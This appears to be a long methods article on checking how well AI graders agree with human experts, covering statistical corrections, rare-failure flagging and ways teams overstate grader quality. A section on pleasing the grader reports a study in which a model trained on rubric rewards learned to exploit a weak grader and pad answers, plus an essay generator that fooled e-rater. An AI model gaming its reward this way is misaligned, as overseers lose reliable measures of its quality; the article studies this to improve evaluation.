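OpenAI's HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 as its grader. Borgohain and Mariathas give the grader's macro F1 as 0.709, which is the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met". They also cite the original HealthBench paper's finding that agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between GPT-4.1 and physicians.

Physicians judged that 77.0% of the criteria were met, so an empty rule that always answered "met" would match 77.0% of their judgments. Two physicians judging the same case agreed about 78% of the time. Raw agreement therefore hardly distinguishes a physician from the empty rule, even though the physicians' kappa would be about 0.38 and the rule's would be 0.

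Macro F1 does distinguish GPT-4.1 from the program that always answers "met". The program would have an F1 of 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", which average 0.44, compared with GPT-4.1's 0.709. A reader can also estimate how a physician would do. If two physicians each answer "met" 77% of the time and disagree on 22% of cases, they both answer "met" on 66% and "not met" on 12%. One physician's F1 scores against the other are then 0.66 / 0.77 = 0.86 for "met" and 0.12 / 0.23 = 0.52 for "not met", which average 0.69.

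GPT-4.1's 0.709 is about the same as the estimate for physicians, which supports the claim that GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. The estimate pools all the criteria, so the two figures would be less comparable if the original calculation averaged the criteria separately. Matching the physicians' agreement is also not a very demanding standard, because their kappa with each other is about 0.38.

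The range of 55% to 75% is harder to interpret. Borgohain and Mariathas divide the cases into seven groups, such as emergency referrals, and physicians disagreed on 19% to 30% of the cases in each, which means they agreed on 70% to 81%. The 55% to 75% range probably comes from a different measure or a finer grouping, so a reader shouldn't compare it directly with the 77% from the empty rule.

### Checking the labels behind the headline results

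A team can also check whether its conclusions hold when people replace the AI grader. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) did this in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, a study of models with hidden behaviors. One model, for example, answered in French whenever the prompt contained a particular string. The researchers compared their method, SAR, with an earlier one, Introspection Adapters (IA). SAR trains a small add-on that gets a model to describe its hidden behavior when asked.

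AI graders judged whether each of the models' descriptions named the true behavior. If it didn't, they judged whether the model had invented a different one. If it did, they also judged for some models whether the description was broad, such as "I give false information", or only repeated examples from the training data.

Some of these labels combine several decisions. If three successive decisions are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. Kutsyk and Zieliński therefore checked the final labels instead of each decision. Their six raters were the first author, three unpaid volunteers, and two AI models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. None of them saw the AI grader's label or which method had produced the description. The table gives the AI graders' kappa with these raters.

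| Label | Descriptions checked | Volunteers' majority | First author | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Majority of all raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the true behavior | 173 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Invents a behavior | 97 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Broad or narrow | 69 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The volunteers labeled only some of the descriptions, and their 0.18 in the last row is based on nine. On the first label, the author and the two AI raters agreed with one another more (0.64 to 0.66) than any of them agreed with the AI grader, so unclear cases don't fully explain the grader's mistakes. The grader was too generous, crediting about 25% more descriptions with naming the true behavior than the majority of the human raters did. People confirmed 64% of the descriptions it credited.

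The graders did poorly, but this doesn't affect every conclusion equally. Kutsyk and Zieliński calculated how often raters confirmed each kind of label and used those rates to correct the results for the full data.

| Result | According to the AI graders | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Which method names the true behavior more often | IA ahead in 3 of 7 settings | Same order in 6 of 7; SAR overtakes IA in one |
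| Descriptions that invent a behavior | IA 59%, SAR 29% | IA 59%, SAR 35% |
| SAR's broad descriptions for a model trained to give false answers | 420 of 500 | about 110 to 150 |
| Broad descriptions for a model trained to name former German cities | IA 37, SAR 13 | IA about 4, SAR about 11 |

SAR invents behaviors less often according to every group of raters, though its advantage shrinks. With the volunteers' labels alone, the rates are 51% and 40%, which is hard to describe as "roughly halving" the problem. The number of broad descriptions falls by about two thirds or more, and one comparison reverses. The paper includes all this in an appendix, which is unusually useful because the kappas alone would give a reader little idea which results to doubt.

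The check has weaknesses too. Many of the corrections for individual settings are imprecise because they use only about seven descriptions per method and verdict. The first author is a rater with an interest in the result, and may sometimes have guessed the method from the wording. In the paper's examples, IA's descriptions often begin "I will", while SAR's often use phrases like "I tend to" or "I can start to".

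The corrections also apply only to the rates for single descriptions, not to the study's main measure. For that measure, Kutsyk and Zieliński asked each question five times and counted a success if at least one of the five descriptions named the true behavior, which magnifies the effect of false positives. If the AI grader wrongly credits 5% of descriptions and its errors are independent, a model that never names its behavior will still succeed on 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23% of questions. The size of SAR's advantage on the main measure therefore remains uncertain.

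### Three levels of disclosure in one announcement

Companies often disclose much less when they announce a new model. OpenAI's December 2025 announcement of GPT-5.2 contains three kinds of evidence that look much the same in a list of scores. For GDPval, it says that expert human judges graded the work. For factual accuracy, it says that other models found the errors and "may make errors themselves", but it doesn't give a figure for how often those models agree with experts. For an internal test on investment-banking spreadsheets, where the average score rose from 59.1% to 68.4%, it doesn't say who or what did the grading.

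The factual accuracy result shows why the missing figure matters. With web search, the share of ChatGPT answers containing errors fell from 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 6.1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, a relative reduction of about 30%. If the AI graders miss half of each model's answers with errors and flag no error-free ones, the true rates are 17.6% and 12.2%. The relative reduction is the same, but both error rates are twice those reported.

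If the newer model's errors are harder to spot, the reported improvement may not be real. Suppose the AI graders catch 70% of the older model's errors and 50% of the newer one's. The true error rates would then be 8.8 / 0.70 = 12.6% and 6.1 / 0.50 = 12.2%, which are nearly equal. There is no evidence that this happened, and a real improvement seems more likely. But even a few hundred expert-checked answers from each model would have let readers judge the risk. The risk is greater for the result without search, where the reported error rates were 12.7% and 12.0%, because a very slight difference in how the graders treated the two models could produce that gap.

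GDPval's disclosure is good by comparison. It reports its figures in enough detail for a reader to find the problem with the 65.7%, while the factual accuracy result has no agreement figure.

### What a reader needs

To check a claim that an AI grader is good enough, a reader needs:

- a table of the experts' grades against the AI grader's, or at least how often each gave each grade, to calculate what a grader that always gave the same answer would get
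- the experts' agreement with one another, on the same items and by the same formula
- who the experts were, how many graded each item, and what they could see or guess about its author
- the number of separate tasks, questions or documents, with confidence intervals that allow for the choice of them
- the number and type of items left out, including any the AI grader failed to grade
- the average grade from experts and from the AI grader for each model, especially any model related to the grader
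- whether anyone used the same items to train the grader or adjust its instructions
- the report's main results recalculated with expert grades, at least on a sample

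## Using the grader on new models and correcting its scores

Suppose a company validates an AI grader on its current chatbot. The grader flags 80% of the defective answers and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. If 2% of the chatbot's answers are defective, the grader flags

0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.5%

of all its answers. The company then tests a newer chatbot, whose mistakes are harder to spot, and the grader catches only 40% of them. If 4% of the newer chatbot's answers are defective, the grader flags

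0.04 × 0.40 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 6.4%

The newer chatbot has twice as many defects, but the team sees a tiny improvement. More AI grading won't help, because it would only measure the 6.4% more precisely.

### Why the error rates change

A grader's catch rate can fall as the models it grades improve, even if the grader itself gets no worse, because developers tend to fix blatant errors first. Suppose a grader catches 95% of blatant errors and 35% of subtle ones. It catches 80% of all errors when three quarters of them are blatant, but only 41% when a tenth are.

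In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured how much graders' error rates can differ between the models being graded. Two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and AI graders judged whether each answer was right. Fiedler measures a grader's skill with Youden's J, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags good and bad answers equally often.

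In biology, a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, had a J of 0.53 when grading Qwen's answers but only 0.18 when grading Gemma 3's. In mathematics, its J on Gemma 3's answers was 0.64. The same grader was therefore decent or nearly useless depending on the subject and on which model's answers it graded. In biology, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw grades put it 11.5 points behind.

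The grader itself can also change. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. A vendor upgraded the model behind one of the company's graders, and the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The team had to investigate before it could confirm that only the measurement had changed. The drop was too large to overlook, but if the upgrade had moved the pass rate by two points, the team might well have taken it for a real change in quality.

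### Correcting for known error rates

If a team knows the grader's error rates, it can work backwards from the flagged share to the defect rate:

defect rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI graders and adds a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in the error rates. For the older chatbot, the formula gives (6.5 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 2%, which is correct.

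The formula works even if the share of defects changes, but only if the two error rates are the same on the new answers as on the answers where the team measured them. If the newer chatbot made the same kinds of mistakes as the older one, but in 10% of its answers, the grader would flag 12.5%, and the formula would correctly give 10%. With the subtler mistakes, the old error rates give (6.4 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 1.9%, less than half the true 4%. To get the right figure, the team would need to know that the catch rate had fallen to 40%.

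A second problem is that when defects are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. Suppose the team got its 5% by finding 10 false alarms among 200 sound answers. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.7% to 9%. At 2.7%, the older chatbot's corrected defect rate is 4.9%, and at 9% it is below zero. Estimating the false-alarm rate to within half a point would take over 7,000 expert-graded sound answers, and with that much expert grading, the team could count the defects directly.

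The correction has produced impossible results in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an AI grader to check whether recommended titles existed in a catalog. For one set of film recommendations, experts had labeled only three titles as missing from the catalog, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to estimate how often scientific reviewers made similar points, and had firmer estimates of its grader's accuracy. The grader had correctly recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The paper still had to assume that these rates held for all 65,704 pairs.

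### Correcting with a fresh expert sample

The other correction doesn't need stable error rates. Experts grade a random sample of the new model's answers, and the team adds the average difference between their grades and the AI's to the AI's overall average:

estimate = AI average on all answers + average of (expert grade − AI grade) on the sample

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. It assumes that the sample is drawn at random from the answers the team wants to score and that the experts' grades are right.

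Suppose the newer chatbot gives 10,000 answers and the AI grader flags 6.4% of them. Experts grade a random 500 and find 20 defects (4%). The AI grader catches 8 of the 20 and wrongly flags 24 sound answers, so it flags 32 of the 500 (6.4%). The estimate is

6.4% + (4.0% − 6.4%) = 4.0%

This is correct, but the experts' 500 grades gave 4.0% by themselves. The AI grades were supposed to make the estimate more precise, but here the correction widens the 95% margin from about ±1.7 points to about ±2.4. The experts found only 20 defects but disagreed with the AI on 36 answers, so the difference between the two sets of grades varies more from answer to answer than the experts' grades do.

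The usual remedy is to give the AI grades a weight, λ:

estimate = expert average on the sample + λ × (AI average on all answers − AI average on the sample)

With λ = 1, this is essentially the plain version, and with λ = 0, it ignores the AI's grades. The best weight depends on how closely the AI's grades track the experts'. In the example, it is about 0.2, which gives a margin of ±1.65 points, hardly better than using the experts alone. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that the weighted version is also more precise than the Rogan-Gladen formula for pass-or-fail grades.

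A team still needs new expert grades for a new chatbot. It can't instead reuse the difference measured on the older chatbot, where the experts' rate was 4.5 points below the AI grader's.

| Newer chatbot | True defect rate | AI flags | Rogan-Gladen with old error rates | Old expert-AI difference | Fresh expert sample, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kinds of error, more often | 10% | 12.5% | 10% | 8% | 10% |
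| Subtler errors | 4% | 6.4% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 4% |

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen formula because it still works in the first row, where the defect rate changes but the error rates don't. Fiedler's biology results are a warning about the second row. With Gemma 4 31B as the grader, the methods gave these estimates of Gemma 3's lead over Qwen, which was really 4.8 points:

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
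|---|---|---|
| Raw AI grades | −11.5 points | −16.5 to −6.3 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −21.8 | −34.1 to −11.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −6.6 | −64.1 to +34.6 |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference | +13.7 | +4.2 to +22.4 |

Sharing the error rates made the mistake in the raw grades about 60% larger and still produced an interval that excluded zero. Only the weighted method got the direction right, but it overstated the lead almost threefold. With twice as many labels, its interval was 8.2 to 18.5 points, which still excludes the true value. When a grader is this weak, the method relies almost entirely on the labeled answers, so an unrepresentative sample of questions could explain the error. Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J and the difference in J between models, and making weaker claims when J is low or the difference is large.

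### How many expert grades are still needed

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, by Jane Paik Kim of Stanford University, treats the AI's grades as a supplement to the experts' and works out how many expert grades the team can save. Suppose the team would need T expert grades without an AI grader. If it collects N AI grades whose squared correlation with the experts' is R², Kim's variance formula can be rearranged to give

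expert grades needed = T × (1 − R²) / (1 − R² × T / N)

With a target of 200, an R² of 0.70 and 2,000 AI grades, the team needs 65 expert grades. With 400 AI grades, it needs 93. Even with unlimited AI grades, it would need 200 × 0.30 = 60, because the AI grades don't explain the remaining 30% of the variance in expert grades.

Kim also shows how to divide the experts' time when the grader is better at some kinds of items than others. With 500 items at an R² of 0.8 and 500 at 0.3, the most efficient plan needs 94 expert grades, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. Spreading the grades evenly would take about 101, by the formula for a single group. The reduction reaches 13% when the R² values are 0.8 and 0.1 but is barely 2% when they are 0.6 and 0.3, so most teams can sample evenly without losing much.

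The plan depends on an R² from a pilot study, which may not hold for a new model. If the pilot's R² is 0.70 but the true figure is 0.40, the 65 expert grades and 2,000 AI grades give only the precision of about 106 expert grades instead of 200. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low R². An R² of 0.70 is also high, since it means a correlation of 0.84. For the newer chatbot in the example, R² is only 0.08, so matching the precision of 500 expert grades would take at least 460 of them.

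*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on this saving for pass-or-fail grades. If the grader agrees with the correct grades at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly, R² can't exceed 0.5. No unbiased method based on random samples can then improve the estimate more than doubling the number of expert grades would. The R² of 0.70 in Kim's example is therefore possible for pass-or-fail grades only if the grader makes fewer mistakes than the model it grades.

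It helps to see how this works on 100 answers. If a model gets 90 right and the grader also makes ten mistakes, the grader's mistakes are as common as the defects it is looking for. How much its grades are worth depends on which mistakes it makes:

| The grader's ten mistakes | Agreement | 100 expert grades plus unlimited AI grades are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Ten false alarms | 90% | 180 expert grades |
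| Five false alarms, five misses | 90% | 125 |
| Ten misses | 90% | 100 |

In the last row, the grader passes everything, so its grades contain no information. Dorner and colleagues prove that this can happen at any agreement rate of at least 50% but below 100%.

They also show that a grader can misrank models that are better than it is. Suppose a grader checks yes-or-no answers against its own, and the models it grades are right wherever it is right. When the grader gets a question wrong, it marks correct answers to that question as mistakes. The best model answers the most of these questions correctly, so it ranks last. This is an extreme case, but when Llama 3 70B graded ten leading models on a multiple-choice benchmark, the ranking was badly out of order, even though Llama's own answers were 79% accurate.

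In experiments with models from 2024 and earlier, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when strong models graded much weaker ones or, by a small margin, when the grader gave probabilities instead of plain verdicts. The proof doesn't depend on which models a team uses, so it also covers newer ones. The limit rises when grading is easier than answering. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the model, for example, the limit goes from two to four. A detailed rubric or a reference answer might achieve that, so the limit of two is most relevant when a grader has to judge difficult work without either.

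### Why most flags are false when failures are rare

Some teams use a grader to find individual failures so that somebody can fix them. They can't correct the average and move on, because a person has to read every flag. Suppose a grader catches 80% of failures:

| Failures in 10,000 answers | Real flags | False flags at a 5% false-alarm rate | Share of flags that are real | False flags at a 1% false-alarm rate | Share of flags that are real |
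|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 450 | 64% | 90 | 90% |
| 200 | 160 | 490 | 25% | 98 | 62% |
| 10 | 8 | 500 | 1.6% | 100 | 7% |

As a product fails less often, the number of real flags falls while the number of false flags hardly changes. A smaller share of the flags are then real, so the grader looks worse even if its error rates stay the same. For half the flags in the last row to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.08%.

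MagicSchool had this problem with the 21 graders it runs on its products, each of which checks for one kind of failure, such as a false claim or an answer that stops abruptly. Over six months, the graders reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations. A second AI model checked every reported failure and didn't confirm 94% of them. When the team ran the graders on 2,482 artificial test cases and checked the results, only 24 of the 4,002 reported failures (0.6%) were real.

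The team made three changes:

- It ran many of the graders up to five times on each case and raised a flag only if every run failed the answer.
- It chose the underlying model separately for each grader.
- It rewrote most of the rubrics to fail only clear violations or to judge the answer as a whole. The grader for excessive praise, for example, had failed answers merely for containing three complimentary phrases.

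Afterwards the graders raised 88 flags on the same cases, of which 43 (49%) were real failures. The 21 graders each judged 2,482 cases, making 52,122 judgments in total, so false flags fell from 7.6% of judgments to about 0.09%. If both checks of the flags were accurate, the original graders had also missed at least 19 real failures, despite raising 4,002 flags.

A grader can easily lower its false-alarm rate by missing more failures. If three runs each caught 80% of failures independently, requiring all three to fail an answer would catch only 51%. The team therefore also tested the graders on 570 planted failures. Every grader caught all the failures planted for it, whereas earlier catch rates had ranged from 73% to 100%. The planted failures were deliberately severe, and the team had dropped the borderline ones. One grader was tested on only 12, so its true catch rate could be as low as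 74% even for failures this obvious.

Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge the other limits. They chose the new settings using the same 2,482 cases that produced the 49%. Fixed rules settled part of the first check, and people did all of the second. They also had no expert grades to measure how many moderate failures the new graders miss. The 49% may not hold in live use, since real failures are rarer there than in cases written to provoke them. The changes clearly made the analysts' queue readable, and a separate system handles urgent safety alerts. A team whose grader was the last check before a student saw an answer should not copy the rule that every run must fail.

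### When systems learn to please the grader

The people or models being graded may also adapt to the grader. The classic demonstration is Perelman's essay generator, which wrote grammatical nonsense using long, rare words. He submitted 38 of its essays to a GRE practice website, where a program called e-rater scored them on a scale of 1 to 6. Sixteen got a 6, including one that contained the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Fourteen of the 16 were between 950 and 999 words long.

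As with a program that grades by counting words, e-rater's agreement with human graders on ordinary essays didn't show how it would score an essay that someone had given the length and vocabulary of a good one without writing it well.

The Educational Testing Service, which makes e-rater, responded by building a detector for the generator's essays. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, report that it perfectly separated them from genuine ones. It flagged only 76 of 434,656 real submissions, and human graders had given all 76 the lowest score or judged them impossible to score. But they acknowledge that the generator is only one way to fool e-rater. Perelman objected that students can't run the generator during an exam, but they can memorize long words and pad their essays.

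The evidence on how much that helps is mixed. When researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer ones, 80% to 90% of e-rater's scores didn't change. But e-rater scored essays by test-takers from mainland China more than half a point higher on average than people did. The company's researchers suggested that memorized passages from coaching schools might be one reason.

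An AI model in training can put much more pressure on a grader than a student can, because it tries huge numbers of answers and the training reinforces whatever scores well. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini's rubric grades as the reward. Three stronger AI graders from different companies checked the results. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with their majority verdict on 83% of the medical criteria, which might have satisfied a team validating it.

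During training, the scores GPT-4o-mini gave rose sharply while the stronger graders' scores leveled off. Among the medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly started to mark as met, the share that all three stronger graders rejected rose from 39% to 65%. A common mistake was to accept an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. The trained model's score on HealthBench, which wasn't part of the training, peaked partway through and then lost a quarter of its gain.

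A better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, largely prevented this, and the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine. But the model then exploited the rubric. Strong AI judges preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78% when they compared the answers without it. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete, but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, so adding material usually raised the score.

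All of these verdicts come from AI judges, so experts might prefer the longer answers. Each setup also had only one training run. Still, the results are good evidence that a grader's agreement rate before training is a poor guide to the answers it will reward afterwards.

In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), researchers graded the model's answers every 20 training steps with both the training grader and a stronger one. If the two graders' scores move apart during training, the model is probably learning to score well with the training grader rather than to give better answers. A fixed bias in either grader can't cause this, because it shifts all of that grader's scores by the same amount. A team that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the version with the best AI score should run the same check, because it is also optimizing against the grader.

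### When to validate again

| What has changed | What the team should do | New expert grades |
|---|---|---|
| The grader's model, prompt or settings | Regrade the stored expert-graded items and compare the results item by item | Not at first |
| The model being graded | Have experts grade a random sample of its answers | Yes |
| The subject, language or type of user | Do the same for the new material and report it separately | Yes |
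| The team trained or chose a model using the grader's scores | Have experts grade the final model's answers, including some comparisons without the rubric | Yes |
| The flagged share moves for no obvious reason | Check whether the grader has changed, then have experts read a random sample | Usually |

The step in the first row takes little work because the experts' grades of the stored answers remain valid when the grader changes. The team should also fix the exact version of the grader's model where the vendor allows it, so that it can't be upgraded without notice. But the stored answers go out of date. If they all come from models two generations old, a new grader may do well on them by catching errors that current models no longer make.

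Experts should read some of the answers that the grader passed, since reading only the flagged ones reveals false alarms but no misses. In the newer chatbot example, 500 random answers contained 20 defects, and the grader caught 8. The 95% interval for its catch rate is about 22% to 61%, so the old figure of 80% no longer applies. A random sample of 100 answers would contain only about four defects, too few to distinguish a 40% catch rate from an 80% one. A team that can afford only 100 expert grades for each new model can still publish the share of answers the grader flagged, but it shouldn't use those shares to claim that the newer model has fewer defects.

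## How a team can persuade itself that its grader is good enough

The people who validate an AI grader are often the people who built it, and they usually need it to work. They decide which prompt to use, which statistic to report, which items to leave out and which disagreements to recheck. Each decision can be sensible, but if the team makes these decisions after seeing the AI's grades, it will tend to choose whatever makes the grader look better. The reported result can then improve a lot even though the grader hasn't changed.

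### Rewriting the prompt on the validation items

Suppose a team writes 20 versions of a grading prompt, and each version's true rate of agreement with the experts is 75%. On a sample of 100 answers, each version's score has a standard deviation of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100), or 4.3 points. The highest of 20 independent scores averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring prompt will show about 83% agreement. On 100 new answers, it would typically fall back to about 75%.

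| Prompts tried | Best score on 100 items | Best score on 400 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 79% | 77% |
| 20 | 83% | 79% |
| 50 | 84% | 80% |

The table somewhat exaggerates the problem, because versions of one prompt tend to make the same mistakes. If their scores correlate at 0.5, the best of 20 will score about 81% on 100 items. Some versions may also really be better than others, and then picking the winner is a good idea, but it is still a mistake to report the score that made it the winner.

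*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind OpRaise's results on essay marking, avoided this by splitting the essays. The researchers tried 27 prompts per model on 153 essays, picked one prompt for each model, and measured accuracy on the other 608. They picked the prompts by average error so that they weren't tuning weighted kappa, the main measure they planned to report. They used the same prompt for each model at all three universities because the best prompt for each university was unstable, which isn't surprising given that only 27 of the 153 essays came from Cambridge.

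Changing the prompt can also alter which way a grader errs without much affecting its accuracy. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models check answers to hard questions against the correct answers. With detailed prompts, the share of the graders' errors that came from passing wrong answers fell by 28.9 percentage points. Only about 3.5% of all verdicts were errors, so this shift amounts to roughly six answers in 600. That could still change which of two close models a team ranks higher, and the team would have no reason to prefer one prompt over the other based on its agreement figure.

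The same freedom can change a study's conclusions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 18 models to redo the labeling for 37 tasks from published social science research, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the labels. By choosing a convenient model and one of a few paraphrased prompts, a researcher could have found a statistically significant effect for 94% of the hypotheses where the correct labels showed none. Even researchers who weren't seeking a particular result could have gone wrong, because a reasonable set-up chosen at random led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time with the best models tested, most often by missing a real effect. The study tested hypotheses rather than agreement with experts, but a team validating a grader makes the same choices of model and prompt.

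### Choosing the statistic and the human baseline afterwards

A team can compare its grader with human experts in 48 ways using a single set of grades, if it chooses among four statistics, three ways of counting "cannot assess", pooled or separate criteria, and a raw or matched human baseline (4 × 3 × 2 × 2). The example grader that missed eight of ten bad answers had a kappa of 0.24 and an AC1 of 0.89. A team that calculates both, then reads about the kappa paradox and reports AC1, can defend its choice with respectable arguments, but it probably wouldn't have looked for them if kappa had been 0.80.

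Readers often can't tell whether this has happened. Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed papers and found that researchers treat ties, refusals and invalid outputs in different ways and almost never present their approach as a deliberate choice. The approach can matter a lot, as it probably did for ties in Norman and colleagues' MT-Bench figures.

A team has just as much freedom in choosing its human baseline. Corsi and colleagues had only one human mark per essay, so they took their baseline from earlier studies, in which correlations between human markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. In their study, GPT-5.4's correlation with the human marks at Cambridge was 0.67. A team could compare this with the lowest human figure and announce that its grader outperforms human markers, even though the same result falls well short of the highest figure. The models' correlations at Manchester Metropolitan and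 Nottingham were close to the bottom of the human range or below it, so validating them at Cambridge alone would have made them look much readier than they were.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents plan experiments, shows that even when a team sets its pass mark in advance, the result can depend on which expert it compares the grader with, or whether it averages the two. The pass mark was a correlation of 0.70. On one of the graded skills, designing experiments that can tell hypotheses apart, the AI grader's correlation was 0.82 with one expert and 0.58 with the other, which averages to almost exactly 0.70. The paper reports both figures and doesn't claim a clear pass on this skill. It also gives the confidence interval for the two experts' correlation with each other, −0.26 to 0.91, which is too wide for the human baseline to settle whether the grader is good enough.

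### Dropping the items the grader handles badly

Suppose an AI grader agrees with experts on 160 of 200 answers, or 80%. The team reads the 40 disagreements and finds that the rubric was ambiguous in 16 of them. It drops those 16, and agreement rises to 160 out of 184, or 87%.

The 16 rubrics may have been ambiguous, but the team looked for ambiguity only where the grader had done badly. If a quarter of the 160 agreements had the same fault, dropping those as well would leave 120 agreements out of 144, or 83%. To be fair, the team should decide which items are faulty before anyone sees the AI's grades. Even then, the higher figure applies only to items with clear rubrics, so the grader shouldn't grade the ambiguous ones unsupervised.

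The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the United States, has long warned in its statistical guidance that leaving out difficult cases makes a test look better than it will be in use. It asks researchers to report how many subjects they planned to test, tested, analyzed and omitted. If a test gives some unclear results, the FDA suggests calculating performance twice, counting the unclear results first as positive and then as negative. Few AI papers do this much, although the GDPval paper did disclose its excluded tasks.

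### Re-examining only the disagreements

Rechecking only the answers where an AI grader and the experts disagree feels like extra care, but it can raise agreement without any change in the grader. Suppose the AI agrees with the experts on 75 of 100 answers. The team asks the experts to recheck the other 25, and they decide that the AI was right on about half. After the team corrects the reference grades, agreement rises from 75% to about 87.5%, although the AI's grades are the same as before.

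Reviewing only the cases where the grader and the experts disagree can only raise the agreement rate, because it can turn disagreements into agreements but not the reverse. The FDA calls this practice discrepant resolution and points out that even flipping a coin to settle each disagreement would raise the rate.

In one example from the guidance, a new test and an existing one agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. A more reliable test, which the guidance treats as the truth, is then run on the other nine and matches the new test on eight. Counting those eight as agreements raises the figure to 99.5%. But running the reliable test on the 211 agreements too shows that the new and existing tests were both wrong on seven of them. The new test was therefore right on 212 patients, or 96.4%, and made eight mistakes rather than the one implied by the revised figure.

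Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study has a milder version of this problem. To decide which of the 600 answers were correct, they took the majority verdict wherever at least 90% of their 60 AI graders agreed, and resolved the other 47 by hand. The graders therefore set 553 of the labels they were scored against. They were unanimous on 429 answers and at least 90% agreed on another 124, so their measured average accuracy had to be at least (429 + 0.9 × 124) / 600 = 90%, whatever the truth was. The reported average of 96.5% is probably not far off, because the graders were given the correct answers and a unanimous mistake would be unusual. On a task without an answer key, the same method could hide any error that the graders share.

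Investigating disagreements is still worthwhile if the team keeps the original figure. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for joint infections, is a good example. The researchers ran further tests on the samples where the panel and the comparison method disagreed. They reported the results but didn't use them to recalculate the panel's performance.

### What happens when experts see the AI's grade

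A team can also save its experts time by showing them the AI's grade and asking whether they agree. In *RobustMAD* (2026), a benchmark of AI assistants for industrial inspection, five experts saw the AI grader's scores and explanations for 370 questions and marked each score "y" or "n". *RobustMAD* acknowledges that blind scoring reduces anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen, but argues that giving five separate scores to every answer would have been too laborious. Blind scores on even 50 of the 370 questions would have given some idea of how much seeing the AI's scores influenced the experts.

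In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) compared an AI grader with three people trained in grading business-school cases. The three wrote their own rubrics and each graded the same ten answers before seeing anything from the AI grader. Their scores were within 10 percentage points of the AI's only 40% of the time, and the AI was 6.4 points more lenient on average. After seeing the AI's score and reasoning, they called its grading acceptable or mainly acceptable 96% of the time.

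The drop from 96% to 40% isn't all due to influence. "Mainly acceptable" is a much easier test than a score within 10 points, and the three people had used their own rubrics. They were within 10 points of one another only 47% of the time, so the AI grader did nearly as well as a person. But a team that had asked only the last question would have seen the 96% and not known that the blind scores were so far apart.

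The best recent experiment on experts is in *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026). Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They first scored without seeing the AI grader's output, then saw its scores and reasons and could revise their own scores. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points.

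The experts flagged 44% of these planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the AI's correct scores. Even when a planted score was off by four points, the largest error possible on the scale, they flagged only 55%. They revised only 17% of their own scores where the AI was right and 21% where the error was planted. Yet the experts' agreement with one another on the videos' unaltered scores rose, from a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38 to 0.50.

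That rise in agreement doesn't show that the experts graded better. Experts who all move a little towards the same score will agree more, whether or not that score is right. Practice may also explain some of the rise, and this can't be ruled out because no group scored the videos a second time without the AI.

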